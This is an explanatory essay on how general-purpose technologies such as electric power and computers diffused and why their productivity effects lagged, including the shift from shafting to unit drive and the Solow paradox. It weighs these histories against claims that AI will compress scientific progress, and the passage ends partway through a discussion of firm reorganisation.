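# How fast general-purpose technologies spread, and what that means for claims of AI-compressed progress

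## What is a general-purpose technology, and what does a diffusion lag measure?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Economists study them because a few such technologies seem to have driven long stretches of economic growth, and because that growth has often come late. Electric power and computers were both on the market for decades before they raised productivity across the economy. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy, and from light use to intensive use. A diffusion lag is the time between an invention becoming usable and either its broad use or its broad economic effect. Broad use and broad economic effect can come decades apart, and writers often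 don't say which they mean. Interest in these lags has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers expect AI to compress fifty or a hundred years of scientific progress into five or ten.

Economists often shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT. This is unrelated to the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of neural network.

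### The three features

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper that became a journal article in 1995. They objected that growth models could not distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of one more electronic gadget, and proposed that in any period a handful of technologies differ from the rest in three ways. First, they are pervasive, because each performs a generic function that a great many products and processes need, such as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and the electric motor, or binary logic for electronics. Second, they have a large potential for technical improvement, so the function gets cheaper and better for a long time. Third, they bring "innovational complementarities", meaning that a better core technology makes research in the industries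 that use it more productive.

A CT scanner, for example, collects and processes millions of pieces of information within seconds, so its design depends on cheap electronics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put the price of a kilobit of computer memory at over four dollars in the early 1970s and at less than one cent two decades later. If a scanner needed 10,000 kilobits, the memory alone would have cost more than $40,000 at the first price and less than $100 at the second. At the second price, a year of design work can produce a scanner that far more hospitals can afford, so the same research is worth more because of an improvement in another industry.

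New uses for chips also lead manufacturers to make more of them, and as they do, they learn to make chips more cheaply, which opens further uses. But a chip maker collects only part of the value that its improvements create for scanner makers, and scanner makers collect only part of the value that their orders create for other chip buyers. Each side also has to guess what the other will invent next. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary market purchases, both will innovate "too little, too late". Some delay therefore follows from the nature of these technologies, in addition to the time it takes to rebuild factories and retrain workers.

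Users of a new technology must also rebuild and retrain. Bresnahan, writing about information technology, called what users must do themselves "co-invention". A computer system only enables a firm to invent valuable uses, and the firm often has to change its business and organisation before the system succeeds. The broader term for such spending is complementary investment, which covers the new buildings, skills, software, procedures and rules that a technology needs before it pays off. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, whose main case is factory electrification, David and Wright (1999) added changes in how people define tasks and products, and political adjustments where a technology shifts income from one group to another. They regarded such changes as inherently subject to delay.

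### Which technologies deserve the label

David and Wright also worried that the term was being applied too broadly. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw had listed technologies from the waterwheel and the railway to lasers and the internet, along with ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. Another contributor to the same volume proposed chemical engineering. David and Wright doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggested that some entries were branches of deeper breakthroughs. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), an American government reference page, still includes the factory system and chemical engineering alongside steam and electricity. By contrast, some scholars accept only steam, electrification and, with more hesitation, information technology.

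Other critics doubt that the category is useful. The economic historian Alexander Field pointed out that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has general uses and hardly matters. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answered that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, and that a narrower invention can also have large effects under the theory. The reply about the pen is sound, but the reply about the gin implies that the label cannot be a guide to which inventions matter most economically.

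The dispute that matters more for studying lags is whether the definition should require a large effect on the whole economy. Some economists include this requirement, but Bekar and colleagues leave it out, with good reason. If a technology must transform the economy to earn the label, nobody can ask whether and when technologies of this type do so. The requirement would also limit the sample to successes, so it would include only lags that ended. It would exclude hydrogen fuel cells, which Bekar and colleagues think had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread.

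Lasers are the most useful case that Bekar and colleagues discuss. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, and many products could not exist without them, yet lasers caused no great upheaval in the economy. The researchers' explanation is that lasers fitted into the existing structure of firms and infrastructure. One case cannot prove this, but it suggests that long delays come from how much rebuilding a technology requires, not from wide usefulness alone.

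Most economists who have considered generative AI think it is probably a general-purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, found "suggestive evidence" that it is, and an OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reached much the same view. For Baily and colleagues, the label matters because it affects how long growth lasts. An ordinary innovation raises growth only until the market is full, whereas a general-purpose technology keeps improving and so can raise growth again. These judgements rest on the three features, which economists can observe early, rather than on a measured effect on the economy.

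### Five dates

Five events in the life of a technology can serve as the start or the end of a lag:

- invention, when somebody shows that the thing works;
- first commercial product, when a customer can buy it in usable form;
- half adoption, when half of the people or firms that could use it do so at all;
- intensive use, when they have reorganised their main work around it;
- productivity effect, when the gain is visible in statistics for the whole economy.

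An invented technology with round numbers shows how far apart these can lie.

| Event | Year | Years since invention | Years since first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1950 | 0 | n/a |
| First commercial product | 1965 | 15 | 0 |
| Half adoption | 1970 | 20 | 5 |
| Intensive use | 1982 | 32 | 17 |
| Productivity effect | 1990 | 40 | 25 |

The length of a diffusion lag depends on where the count starts and ends. For the same technology, a market researcher who counts from first product to half adoption might report a lag of five years, while a historian who counts from invention to productivity effect might report forty, even if they agree on every fact. Comparing that five-year lag with a forty-year lag for another technology, measured the historian's way, would not show which technology spread faster.

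Real cases raise the same difficulty, and their dates are also open to argument. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, date the breakthrough in computing to the microprocessor of 1971, the first usable products to the personal computers of 1977, and the mass standard to the IBM PC of 1981. Census surveys that they cite found 46 percent of employed American adults using a computer at work in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. The share therefore reached half between 22 and 32 years after the microprocessor, or between 12 and 22 years after the IBM PC. For electricity, they count from the Niagara transmission line of 1896 and treat Edison's Pearl Street power station of 1882 as part of the breakthrough, although Pearl Street already supplied customers in Manhattan. Counting from Pearl Street instead would add fourteen years to every lag for electricity.

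Their AI figures are just as sensitive to the choice of start date. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their job. Esposito and Zhang count that as seven years after the first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019 and that few businesses ever used. It was also about three and a half years after ChatGPT, and more than thirteen after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that they treat as the breakthrough. Choosing the date more carefully doesn't remove the problem because, as Bekar and colleagues explain, a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge with no single founding artefact. The electronic computer went from clearly not qualifying in 1950 to clearly qualifying in 1990, but no particular year marks the change.

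When a technology reaches half adoption depends on who counts as a user and what counts as use. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of firms were using AI in March 2026, and the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent the previous November. Baily and colleagues, who compare the two surveys, attribute much of the gap to coverage. The Census sample represents all American firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey's respondents come heavily from large corporations. A Gallup survey found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, which is half adoption on Gallup's loosest measure, but only 13 percent used it daily.

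Most complementary investment happens between those two events. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path of an innovation into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Its AI examples of the first three stages are language models, code editors built on them, and individuals making simple apps. Adaptation corresponds roughly to intensive use.

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated from 15 technologies in 166 countries that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. A later World Intellectual Property Organization paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, used 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Both averages include poor countries that received technologies long after rich ones did. They measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so they are little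 help in estimating how long a rich country takes to put it to full use after it arrives.

### Two measures of productivity

If a writer measures a diffusion lag up to a technology's effect on productivity, the end point depends on which kind of productivity they mean. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, where capital means machinery, equipment and buildings.

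Take a workshop that makes 1,000 chairs a year in 2,000 hours of work, or half a chair an hour. It buys 30 percent more machinery, works the same hours, and makes 1,120 chairs. Labour productivity has risen 12 percent. To find total factor productivity, economists subtract the contribution of each input, weighted by its share of income. If 70 percent of the workshop's income goes to labour and 30 percent to the owners of capital, the sum is

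growth in total factor productivity = 12% − (0.7 × 0%) − (0.3 × 30%) = 3%.

Three quarters of the gain came from having more machines. The next year the owner rearranges the floor so that wood moves straight from saw to lathe to assembly, and the workshop makes 1,232 chairs with the same hours and the same machines. Labour productivity and total factor productivity both rise by 10 percent. An economy that is buying a lot of new equipment can therefore show higher labour productivity well before total factor productivity rises. Total factor productivity is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a technology has made the economy work better.

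Total factor productivity is a residual, so it includes whatever the statisticians miss. If the workshop spends 100 of its 2,000 hours on training for the new layout, output falls by about 5 percent while recorded hours stay the same. Total factor productivity falls too, even though the workshop has acquired skills that will last for years. This is one reason the productivity effect tends to come last of the five events, and rapid visible innovation can coincide with weak productivity statistics, as it did with computers. Generative AI may be at that stage now. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that adoption is growing rapidly, most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the effect on aggregate productivity so far appears small.

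### The question

Claims that AI will compress scientific progress are mainly claims about invention. Suppose that, in the table above, AI had let researchers make a century's worth of discoveries between 1950 and 1960. If the other gaps stayed the same, the earliest of those discoveries would reach customers in 1965 and the productivity figures in 1990. Science would have moved at ten times its normal speed with no visible effect on the economy of 1960.

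People who expect slow diffusion think the gaps will persist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes their view that regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems become. People who expect fast diffusion reply that earlier technologies could not help with their own introduction, and that sufficiently capable AI could. David and Wright, who helped popularise the comparison between electricity and computers, warned against predicting one technology's path from another's, because that path depends on private decisions and public policies that nobody has yet made. The historical lags are still evidence about AI, and how much weight they deserve determines whether we should expect slow adoption to prevent AI-accelerated science from changing the world within a decade.

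## Why did electric power take four decades to raise factory productivity?

Electric power is the standard example of a long diffusion lag. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with it in 1883, the year after Edison's Pearl Street station opened. Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) remarked that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting a complaint that economists of his own day made about computers. He argued that most of the gain came only after manufacturers stopped fitting motors into steam-age factories and built new ones.

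### From one engine to one motor per machine

A steam-powered factory usually ran all its machines from one engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the arrangement from the writings of engineers who worked with it. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the whole length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines below. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

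A worker could disconnect one machine by shifting its belt, but the shafting kept turning all day however few machines were in use. When the engine or a line shaft broke, production stopped in a whole room or the whole factory. Engineers estimated that turning the shafting against friction took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Since every extra yard of shaft wasted power, it made sense to stack several floors close to the engine. Belts ran between floors through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through the same holes.

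The first factories to use electricity put a motor where the engine had stood and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but its factory floor worked as before. Large firms without such a dam had little reason to switch. By 1891 engineers had worked out that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for firms that needed a little power, because small steam engines were inefficient, but more expensive for firms that needed a lot.

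During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each motor turns a short shaft that serves one group of machines. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, an average of about 120 feet per motor. Group drive let a manager stop one department while the others worked, or run one at night without turning every shaft in the plant. David and Wright credit this partial shutdown to unit drive, the later system of one motor per machine, but the engineers whom Devine cites already had it with group drive. Group drive also allowed more flexible floor plans. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, where belts from a central shaft would have been troublesome.

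Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel usually made up between half a percent and 3 percent of a product's total cost, so even a 25 percent saving lowered total cost by less than 1 percent. A manufacturer who judged electricity by its fuel savings had little reason to switch quickly.

Unit drive removed the shafts altogether and put a motor on each machine. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of operations and haul less half-finished work back and forth. Roofs and walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, and machines no longer had to be near an engine, so factories could be light, single-storey buildings. The clear space overhead made room for lamps, skylights and travelling cranes. The cranes mattered because, as one engineer told a meeting in 1895, loading and unloading machines often took longer than the cutting. A breakdown now stopped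 only one machine, and a growing firm could add a wing without rehanging any shafts.

The drawback of unit drive was that every machine needed its own motor. With group drive, ten machines that each need 5 horsepower at their peak and average 0.8 horsepower over the day can share one motor of little more than 8 horsepower, because they rarely peak together. With unit drive, each machine needs its own 5-horsepower motor, or 50 horsepower in all. In practice, unit drive often took five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, and equipping a plant with it usually cost somewhat more.

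Manufacturers who paid the extra cost reported large gains in output. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised their reports in 1901 and put the gain from electric driving at 20 to 30 percent in many cases, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These estimates came from satisfied customers at engineers' meetings, so they probably overstate the typical gain. Even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal.

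Nobody at the time counted how many factories used each system. Devine dated the spread of unit drive to the years after the First World War from indirect evidence, such as a General Electric engineer who was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. His inference is reasonable, but the date of the most important change is less certain than the horsepower figures might suggest. Unit drive also needs much more motor capacity for the same work, so motors' 78 percent share of horsepower in 1929 probably overstates how much of the work they did.

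### Three slow decades and a surge

David and Wright calculated that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. The surge was mainly in manufacturing, where productivity rose 76 percent over the 1920s, compared with 41 percent in mining, 22 percent in the private economy as a whole and 14 percent in farming.

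The table below combines the electric share with two measures that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick, both with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

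Output per hour rose in every decade, largely because manufacturers were buying a lot of equipment, but output per unit of capital fell by more than a third between 1889 and 1919. Electrification probably contributed to that fall, since many firms added motors to their existing engines and shafting and so owned two sets of equipment for one job. In the 1920s both measures rose, as output grew 64 percent while hours worked fell 5 percent and capital grew only 8 percent.

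Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries between 1909–19 and 1919–29. The exception was transport equipment, which includes cars, where productivity grew strongly in the 1920s but had grown exceptionally fast in the decade before. David and Wright used a distinction from the economist Arnold Harberger, who compared broad productivity growth to yeast and growth in scattered firms and industries to mushrooms. Harberger found the mushroom pattern in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, whereas growth in the 1920s looks like yeast. This makes a cause common to nearly all manufacturing more likely than a run of separate inventions.

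The surge does not seem to be a statistical artefact. The war distorted output around 1919, but even with the war years left out, trend growth in labour productivity rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–29. Bought electricity could also distort the figures. When a factory scraps its steam engine and buys power, its capital falls while the utility's capital rises, so the factory looks more productive than it is. But David and Wright also reported figures that count bought energy as an input, and in these, growth accelerated by about 5 percentage points a year, more than in the simpler figures.

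### Why owners kept their steam factories

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electric power before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. An owner cannot recover what an old building and engine cost, so replacing them makes sense only when the old plant's running cost exceeds a new plant's running cost plus the yearly cost of the money needed to build it.

Consider an invented shoe factory, with round numbers. The old steam plant costs $200,000 a year to run, of which $100,000 is wages. A new electric plant would make the same number of shoes for $160,000, of which $70,000 is wages. It would cost $500,000 to build, and interest and wear come to 10 percent of that, or $50,000 a year. Its full cost is

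$160,000 + $50,000 = $210,000 a year,

so the owner does better to keep the old plant, although the new one is 20 percent cheaper to run.

A competitor who has no factory yet must pay for a building either way. If a new steam plant costs $400,000 to build, its full cost is $240,000 a year ($200,000 to run plus $40,000 in capital costs), so the competitor builds an electric plant. Both owners have chosen correctly, and an industry in which most firms already own steam plants will keep using steam.

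In the next table, the first owner's circumstances change one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above. The examples assume that bought power costs as much as power the owner generates and that building costs stay the same.

| Circumstances | Old steam plant, yearly cost | New electric plant, yearly cost | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few have built such a plant, and mistakes add $100,000 to its cost | $200,000 | $160,000 + $60,000 = $220,000 | keep |
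| Other firms have already made the mistakes | $200,000 | $160,000 + $50,000 = $210,000 | keep |
| A utility sells power, so the plant needs no generators and costs $60,000 less | $200,000 | $160,000 + $44,000 = $204,000 | keep |
| Wages rise by half | $250,000 | $195,000 + $44,000 = $239,000 | replace |

The electric plant gets steadily more attractive for a long time, but the owner doesn't build it until one more change makes it worthwhile. Real factories differ in age and condition, so their owners would not all switch in the same year. Still, this kind of rule can turn gradual improvements in a technology into a long delay followed by rapid adoption.

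Some of the evidence fits the rule well. Utilities found it harder to sell power to firms with generators than to firms building new premises, since few manufacturers would write off working equipment early. Transport equipment, the one group whose productivity growth came early, was also among the fastest-growing industries and so had the most new factories to build. Car makers' new assembly methods could also explain its early productivity growth.

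However, old plant cannot be the whole explanation, because American manufacturing was growing quickly. By Kendrick's estimates, manufacturers had more than three times as much capital in 1919 as in 1899, so they had added at least two thirds of it while electric motors were already on the market. Much of the new capital went into extending old sites, where a new machine had to fit the existing shafts. But many firms were putting up new buildings, and the replacement rule doesn't explain why so few of those used unit drive.

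### Power supply, machine tools and know-how

Before the First World War, manufacturers who wanted electric drive usually had to generate their own electricity. On-site generators supplied 64 percent of factory motor capacity in 1909, but utilities supplied 57 percent in 1919. During that decade utilities had adopted steam turbines, which cost less per unit of power as they got bigger, giving an advantage to companies that could sell to a large area.

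Regulation affected how large an area a utility could serve. Town governments had regulated the early utilities, and a company confined to one town could not spread the cost of a large turbine over a whole region. David and Wright describe political changes that moved utilities largely out of municipal control and under state regulation. Holding companies could then join local systems into regional networks and raise money from investors to expand them. Real electricity prices fell substantially after 1914–17, and electrification sped up.

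Power was too small a part of factories' costs for its price alone to explain much of the delay. If electricity came to 3 percent of the cost of a product, halving its price saved 1.5 percent. Access to electricity probably mattered more. Many small firms could not afford a generating plant, so they rented floor space in a large building along with a share of the power from its turning shaft. Utilities gave these firms electricity for the first time, and in some places the firms were the main source of growth in demand.

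Utilities also increasingly supplied alternating current, which suited a cheaper, simpler type of motor that did not spark. This motor ran at a nearly fixed speed, which was a problem for workshops whose machines did many different jobs. The problem shrank in the first decade of the century as manufacturers bought more specialised machines that each did one job at one speed.

Machine makers also had to adapt, since they had built machines with pulleys for belts for decades. In 1901 few machine tools could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models for motors. That year an engineer complained that real progress required designing tools for motors from the start. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor only as a trend.

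Finally, manufacturers had to learn what electricity was good for. Until the 1890s, most saw it as a way to bring power to the factory, in place of a nearby river or a heap of coal. They then thought of using it to distribute power inside the building, and only later of redesigning production around it. Buying motors was not enough to bring the gains, so some utilities provided expertise along with electricity. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation work without charge.

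### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

David and Wright thought that electrification caused the surge of the 1920s in combination with changes in the labor market. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this immigration, and Congress then sharply restricted it by law in the early 1920s. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher relative to other prices than it had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer in their jobs. In the shoe-factory example, the wage rise finally leads the owner to build.

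David and Wright found that industries with faster growth in output per worker also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital, as one would expect if firms were reorganising and getting more from both. If firms had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, the industries where output per worker rose most would have bought the most machinery, and their output per unit of capital should have grown the least. David and Wright argue that the two causes reinforced each other. For example, an inexperienced worker's mistake does more damage in a factory where material flows continuously from machine to machine, so such a factory gains more from a stable workforce.

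Crocker's figures allow a rough estimate of how much motors contributed. If every factory in the country had switched to electric drive during the 1920s and gained 30 percent, total factor productivity would have risen 30 percent, less than half of the 76 percent that Kendrick measured. The actual contribution would have been smaller, because more than half of capacity was already electric in 1919. Gains may have been greater in the large single-storey plants of the 1920s, which were built after Crocker wrote. But much of the remainder probably came from other innovations that spread at the same time. Henry Ford's moving assembly line was fully developed just before the war, and Ford let other manufacturers study it. Mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processes also spread. David and Wright treat these innovations as subsidiary to electrification, though they admit that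 mechanical handling did not require it. How much of the surge one credits to electric power depends heavily on whether one accepts that classification.

Britain offers another test because it electrified later and under different conditions. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew 0.6 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, with the faster growth after 1929. Output per unit of capital also rose in every manufacturing group in the later period. The improvement followed cheap power and came at a different time from the American one, which is good evidence that electricity mattered.

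But the British gain was much smaller. Wages had jumped in Britain too, so electricity and high wages together were not enough to produce growth on the American scale. David and Wright point to schooling as one difference. American employers could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates, who learned new routines readily, while British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. Within British manufacturing, the 1935 production census shows at best a moderate correlation between an industry's use of electricity and its labour productivity, a weaker link than the national figures suggest.

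David (2000) wrote in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the complementary changes a general-purpose technology needs typically take "decades, rather than years". But by the end of the 1930s British factories had essentially caught up with American ones in their use of electric power, and Japan had shortened its age of steam by electrifying early. David and Wright attribute this to later adopters' ability to copy a finished system without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. The forty-year lag therefore occurred in a country that had to work out the system as it went.

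More recent research challenges the idea that electricity paid off late. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Martin Fiszbein and co-authors, used county-level data on American industries from 1890 to 1940. It compared industries that had used a lot of energy before electrification with those that had used little, in counties nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants. This helps separate the effect of electricity from the possibility that better-run firms were more likely to electrify. The paper found that labour productivity rose rapidly where electricity arrived and stayed higher, and that new investment and reorganisation followed quickly. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, likewise found that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. It links delays in adoption to the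 time needed for power transmission and finance to develop.

These results conflict less with David's account than they seem to. Fiszbein and his co-authors measured labour productivity, which new equipment alone can raise, and national output per hour was rising throughout the slow decades. Both studies also compare electrified producers with others, and large gains in electrified factories could barely affect the national average while there were few of them. In 1909, when motors made up a quarter of capacity, a 20 percent gain in every electrified factory would have raised total output by only about 5 percent.

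If factories became more productive soon after they electrified, as the newer evidence suggests, then most of the four decades passed before adoption, while manufacturers waited for a power supply, suitable machines and a reason to build. A firm that installed group drive in 1905 might still have waited until the 1920s for the larger gain from unit drive. But the forty-year figure mostly reflects how long American industry took to build new factories and power networks, so it is a poor guide to how long a single firm needs to benefit from a new technology.

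## Why did computers take so long to appear in the productivity figures?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book about American manufacturing for the New York Times Book Review. Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who wrote the book, believed that programmable machinery had revolutionized factories, but declined to show that it had raised productivity. Solow (1987), in *We'd Better Watch Out*, called this a cop-out, because productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. Economists named this puzzle the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox, and now use the second term for any period when innovation is visibly rapid but measured productivity grows slowly.

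*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, puts growth in American output per hour at 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.2 percent from 1979 to 1997. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent. Growth in output per hour then revived to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, before falling to 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015, according to Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). In March 2000 Solow told the New York Times that computers were now visible in the statistics. The revival began 14 years after the IBM PC, 24 years after the microprocessor, and 44 years after the first American commercial computer, the UNIVAC of 1951.

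Solow's remark raises two separate questions, why productivity growth fell after 1973 and why computers did not lift it again for two decades. David sorted economists' explanations into three groups. Some economists thought that statisticians were undercounting output. Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers and exaggerated how much firms were spending on them. The third group, which included David, thought that computers would have a large effect, but only after a long and costly transition like that of electric power. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviewed a longer list of explanations, beginning with the possibility that computers were still a small share of the economy.

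David argued that these explanations are compatible, because a new general-purpose technology tends to cause all three problems at once. It brings new products that statisticians struggle to price, raises expectations too early, and takes firms years to learn to use.

### Did statisticians miss the growth?

Statisticians measure real output by dividing the value of what an industry sells by an index of its prices. If the index overstates inflation, the resulting figures understate growth in output and productivity. A commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded in the 1990s that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year.

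David tested whether an error of that size could explain the slowdown. He and Moses Abramovitz estimated that total factor productivity grew 1.45 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Adding the full 1.1 points to the later period raises its growth to 1.14 percent, still below the earlier rate. The correction also assumes that the price indexes were accurate before 1966, which David called extremely dubious. If the same error had existed all along, it would have lowered measured growth in both periods and could not explain why growth fell.

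Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown in productivity growth only if it got worse. It might have, because the economy was shifting towards industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, trade, construction and other services. Their share of private output rose from an average of about 50 percent in 1947–69 to 60 percent in 1969–90. But David calculated that this shift lowered growth in output per hour by only 0.13 points a year, less than 12 percent of the slowdown. Even when he and Abramovitz made the extreme assumption that official prices in these industries overstated inflation by 1.6 points a year, they could explain only 12 percent of the slowdown.

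New products are a more promising cause. Statisticians usually add a new product to a price index only after it has won a substantial share of its market, so they miss the steep price cuts of its early years. If new products make up a growing share of what people buy, the error grows too. David estimated from supermarket data that new items rose from about 9 percent of products on the shelves to about 46 percent between 1975 and 1992. His estimate measures turnover, so it avoids other economists' objection that a longer list of products does not necessarily turn over faster. But David acknowledged that the two hundredth style of running shoe probably improves buyers' lives less than the tenth did, so the missing gains may have been small. Price errors probably hid some growth, but the only calculation here that recovers most of the lost growth relies on the assumption that David rejected.

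### Were there enough computers to matter?

Until the 1990s, computers may simply have been too small a part of the economy to move the figures. The economist Daniel Sichel made this case with the same income-share weighting as in the chair-workshop example. Between 1987 and 1993, the stock of computer hardware grew about 17 percent a year and earned about 0.9 percent of income. Software grew about 15 percent a year and earned about 0.7 percent. Together they contributed

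(0.9% × 17) + (0.7% × 15) ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

to the growth of output. A quarter of a point is useful, but it is small beside a slowdown of about two points.

Bakos (1998), in *The Productivity Payoff of Computers*, cited estimates that information technology made up 30 percent of new capital investment. But computers lose their value within a few years, so much of each year's spending replaces old machines, and the stock of computers stays small compared with buildings and other equipment that last for decades.

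In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) recalled that they had used this kind of calculation in 1994 and concluded that there was no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations". When they repeated it with data to 1999, they found that information technology had become the main source of faster growth. The table shows their breakdown of growth in output per hour in American business, in percentage points a year.

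| Source of growth | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computers, software and communications equipment per hour | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| More of other equipment and buildings per hour | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| More efficient production of computers and chips | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Total factor productivity in everything else | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
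| Total growth in output per hour | 1.53 | 2.57 | 1.04 |

Using computers and making them more efficiently added 0.71 of the 1.04 points, or about two thirds.

Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, found a similar pattern and traced it to prices. Computer prices fell 15 percent a year between 1990 and 1995 and nearly 28 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, so firms bought computers in place of other inputs. Computer hardware's contribution to American growth rose from less than 0.1 percentage points a year in 1959–73 to 0.46 in the late 1990s. Some of the delay between invention and broad economic effect was therefore a wait for computers to become cheap enough to buy in large numbers. That wait depended on the pace of engineering, and firms could not have shortened it by reorganising sooner.

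The calculation assumes that firms earn the same net return on every kind of capital. Oliner and Sichel put that return at about 4 percent in 1997. They estimated that a personal computer also lost about 30 percent of its value a year to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling prices, so it had to earn about 68 cents a year for each dollar invested. Because the method assumes that computers earned this much, it can estimate what they would have added to growth if they had earned a normal return, but it can't test whether they did.

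Even if computers were too scarce to raise productivity growth, their scarcity doesn't explain the slowdown that puzzled Solow. David raised this objection to Sichel. Oliner and Sichel acknowledged that their framework attributes most of the slowdown to "a mysterious deceleration" in total factor productivity.

### Did firms have to reorganise first?

If the slow-transition account is right, computers raise productivity mainly in firms that change how they work, and the gains take years to appear. Economists cannot test this with national statistics, so several have used data on individual firms.

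*Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes a large maker of medical products that bought computer-controlled machinery so that it could offer more varieties. Its workers had learned to be productive by never stopping a machine to switch products, and they kept working that way, so the new flexibility went unused. Management eventually moved the machines to a new site with a handpicked group of young employees who did not know the old habits. This worked so well that managers had the factory's windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. Like manufacturers who had fitted electric motors to steam-age shafting, the firm had put new machines into an old way of working, and it needed a new building to change that.

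Brynjolfsson and Hitt, with Timothy Bresnahan, surveyed about 400 large American firms in the mid-1990s. They asked whether employees worked in self-managing teams, who decided the pace and method of work, and how skilled the workforce was. They matched the answers with records of each firm's computers and output. Firms that combined heavy investment in computers with decentralised work were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers but kept the old organisation could be less productive than firms that had done nothing.

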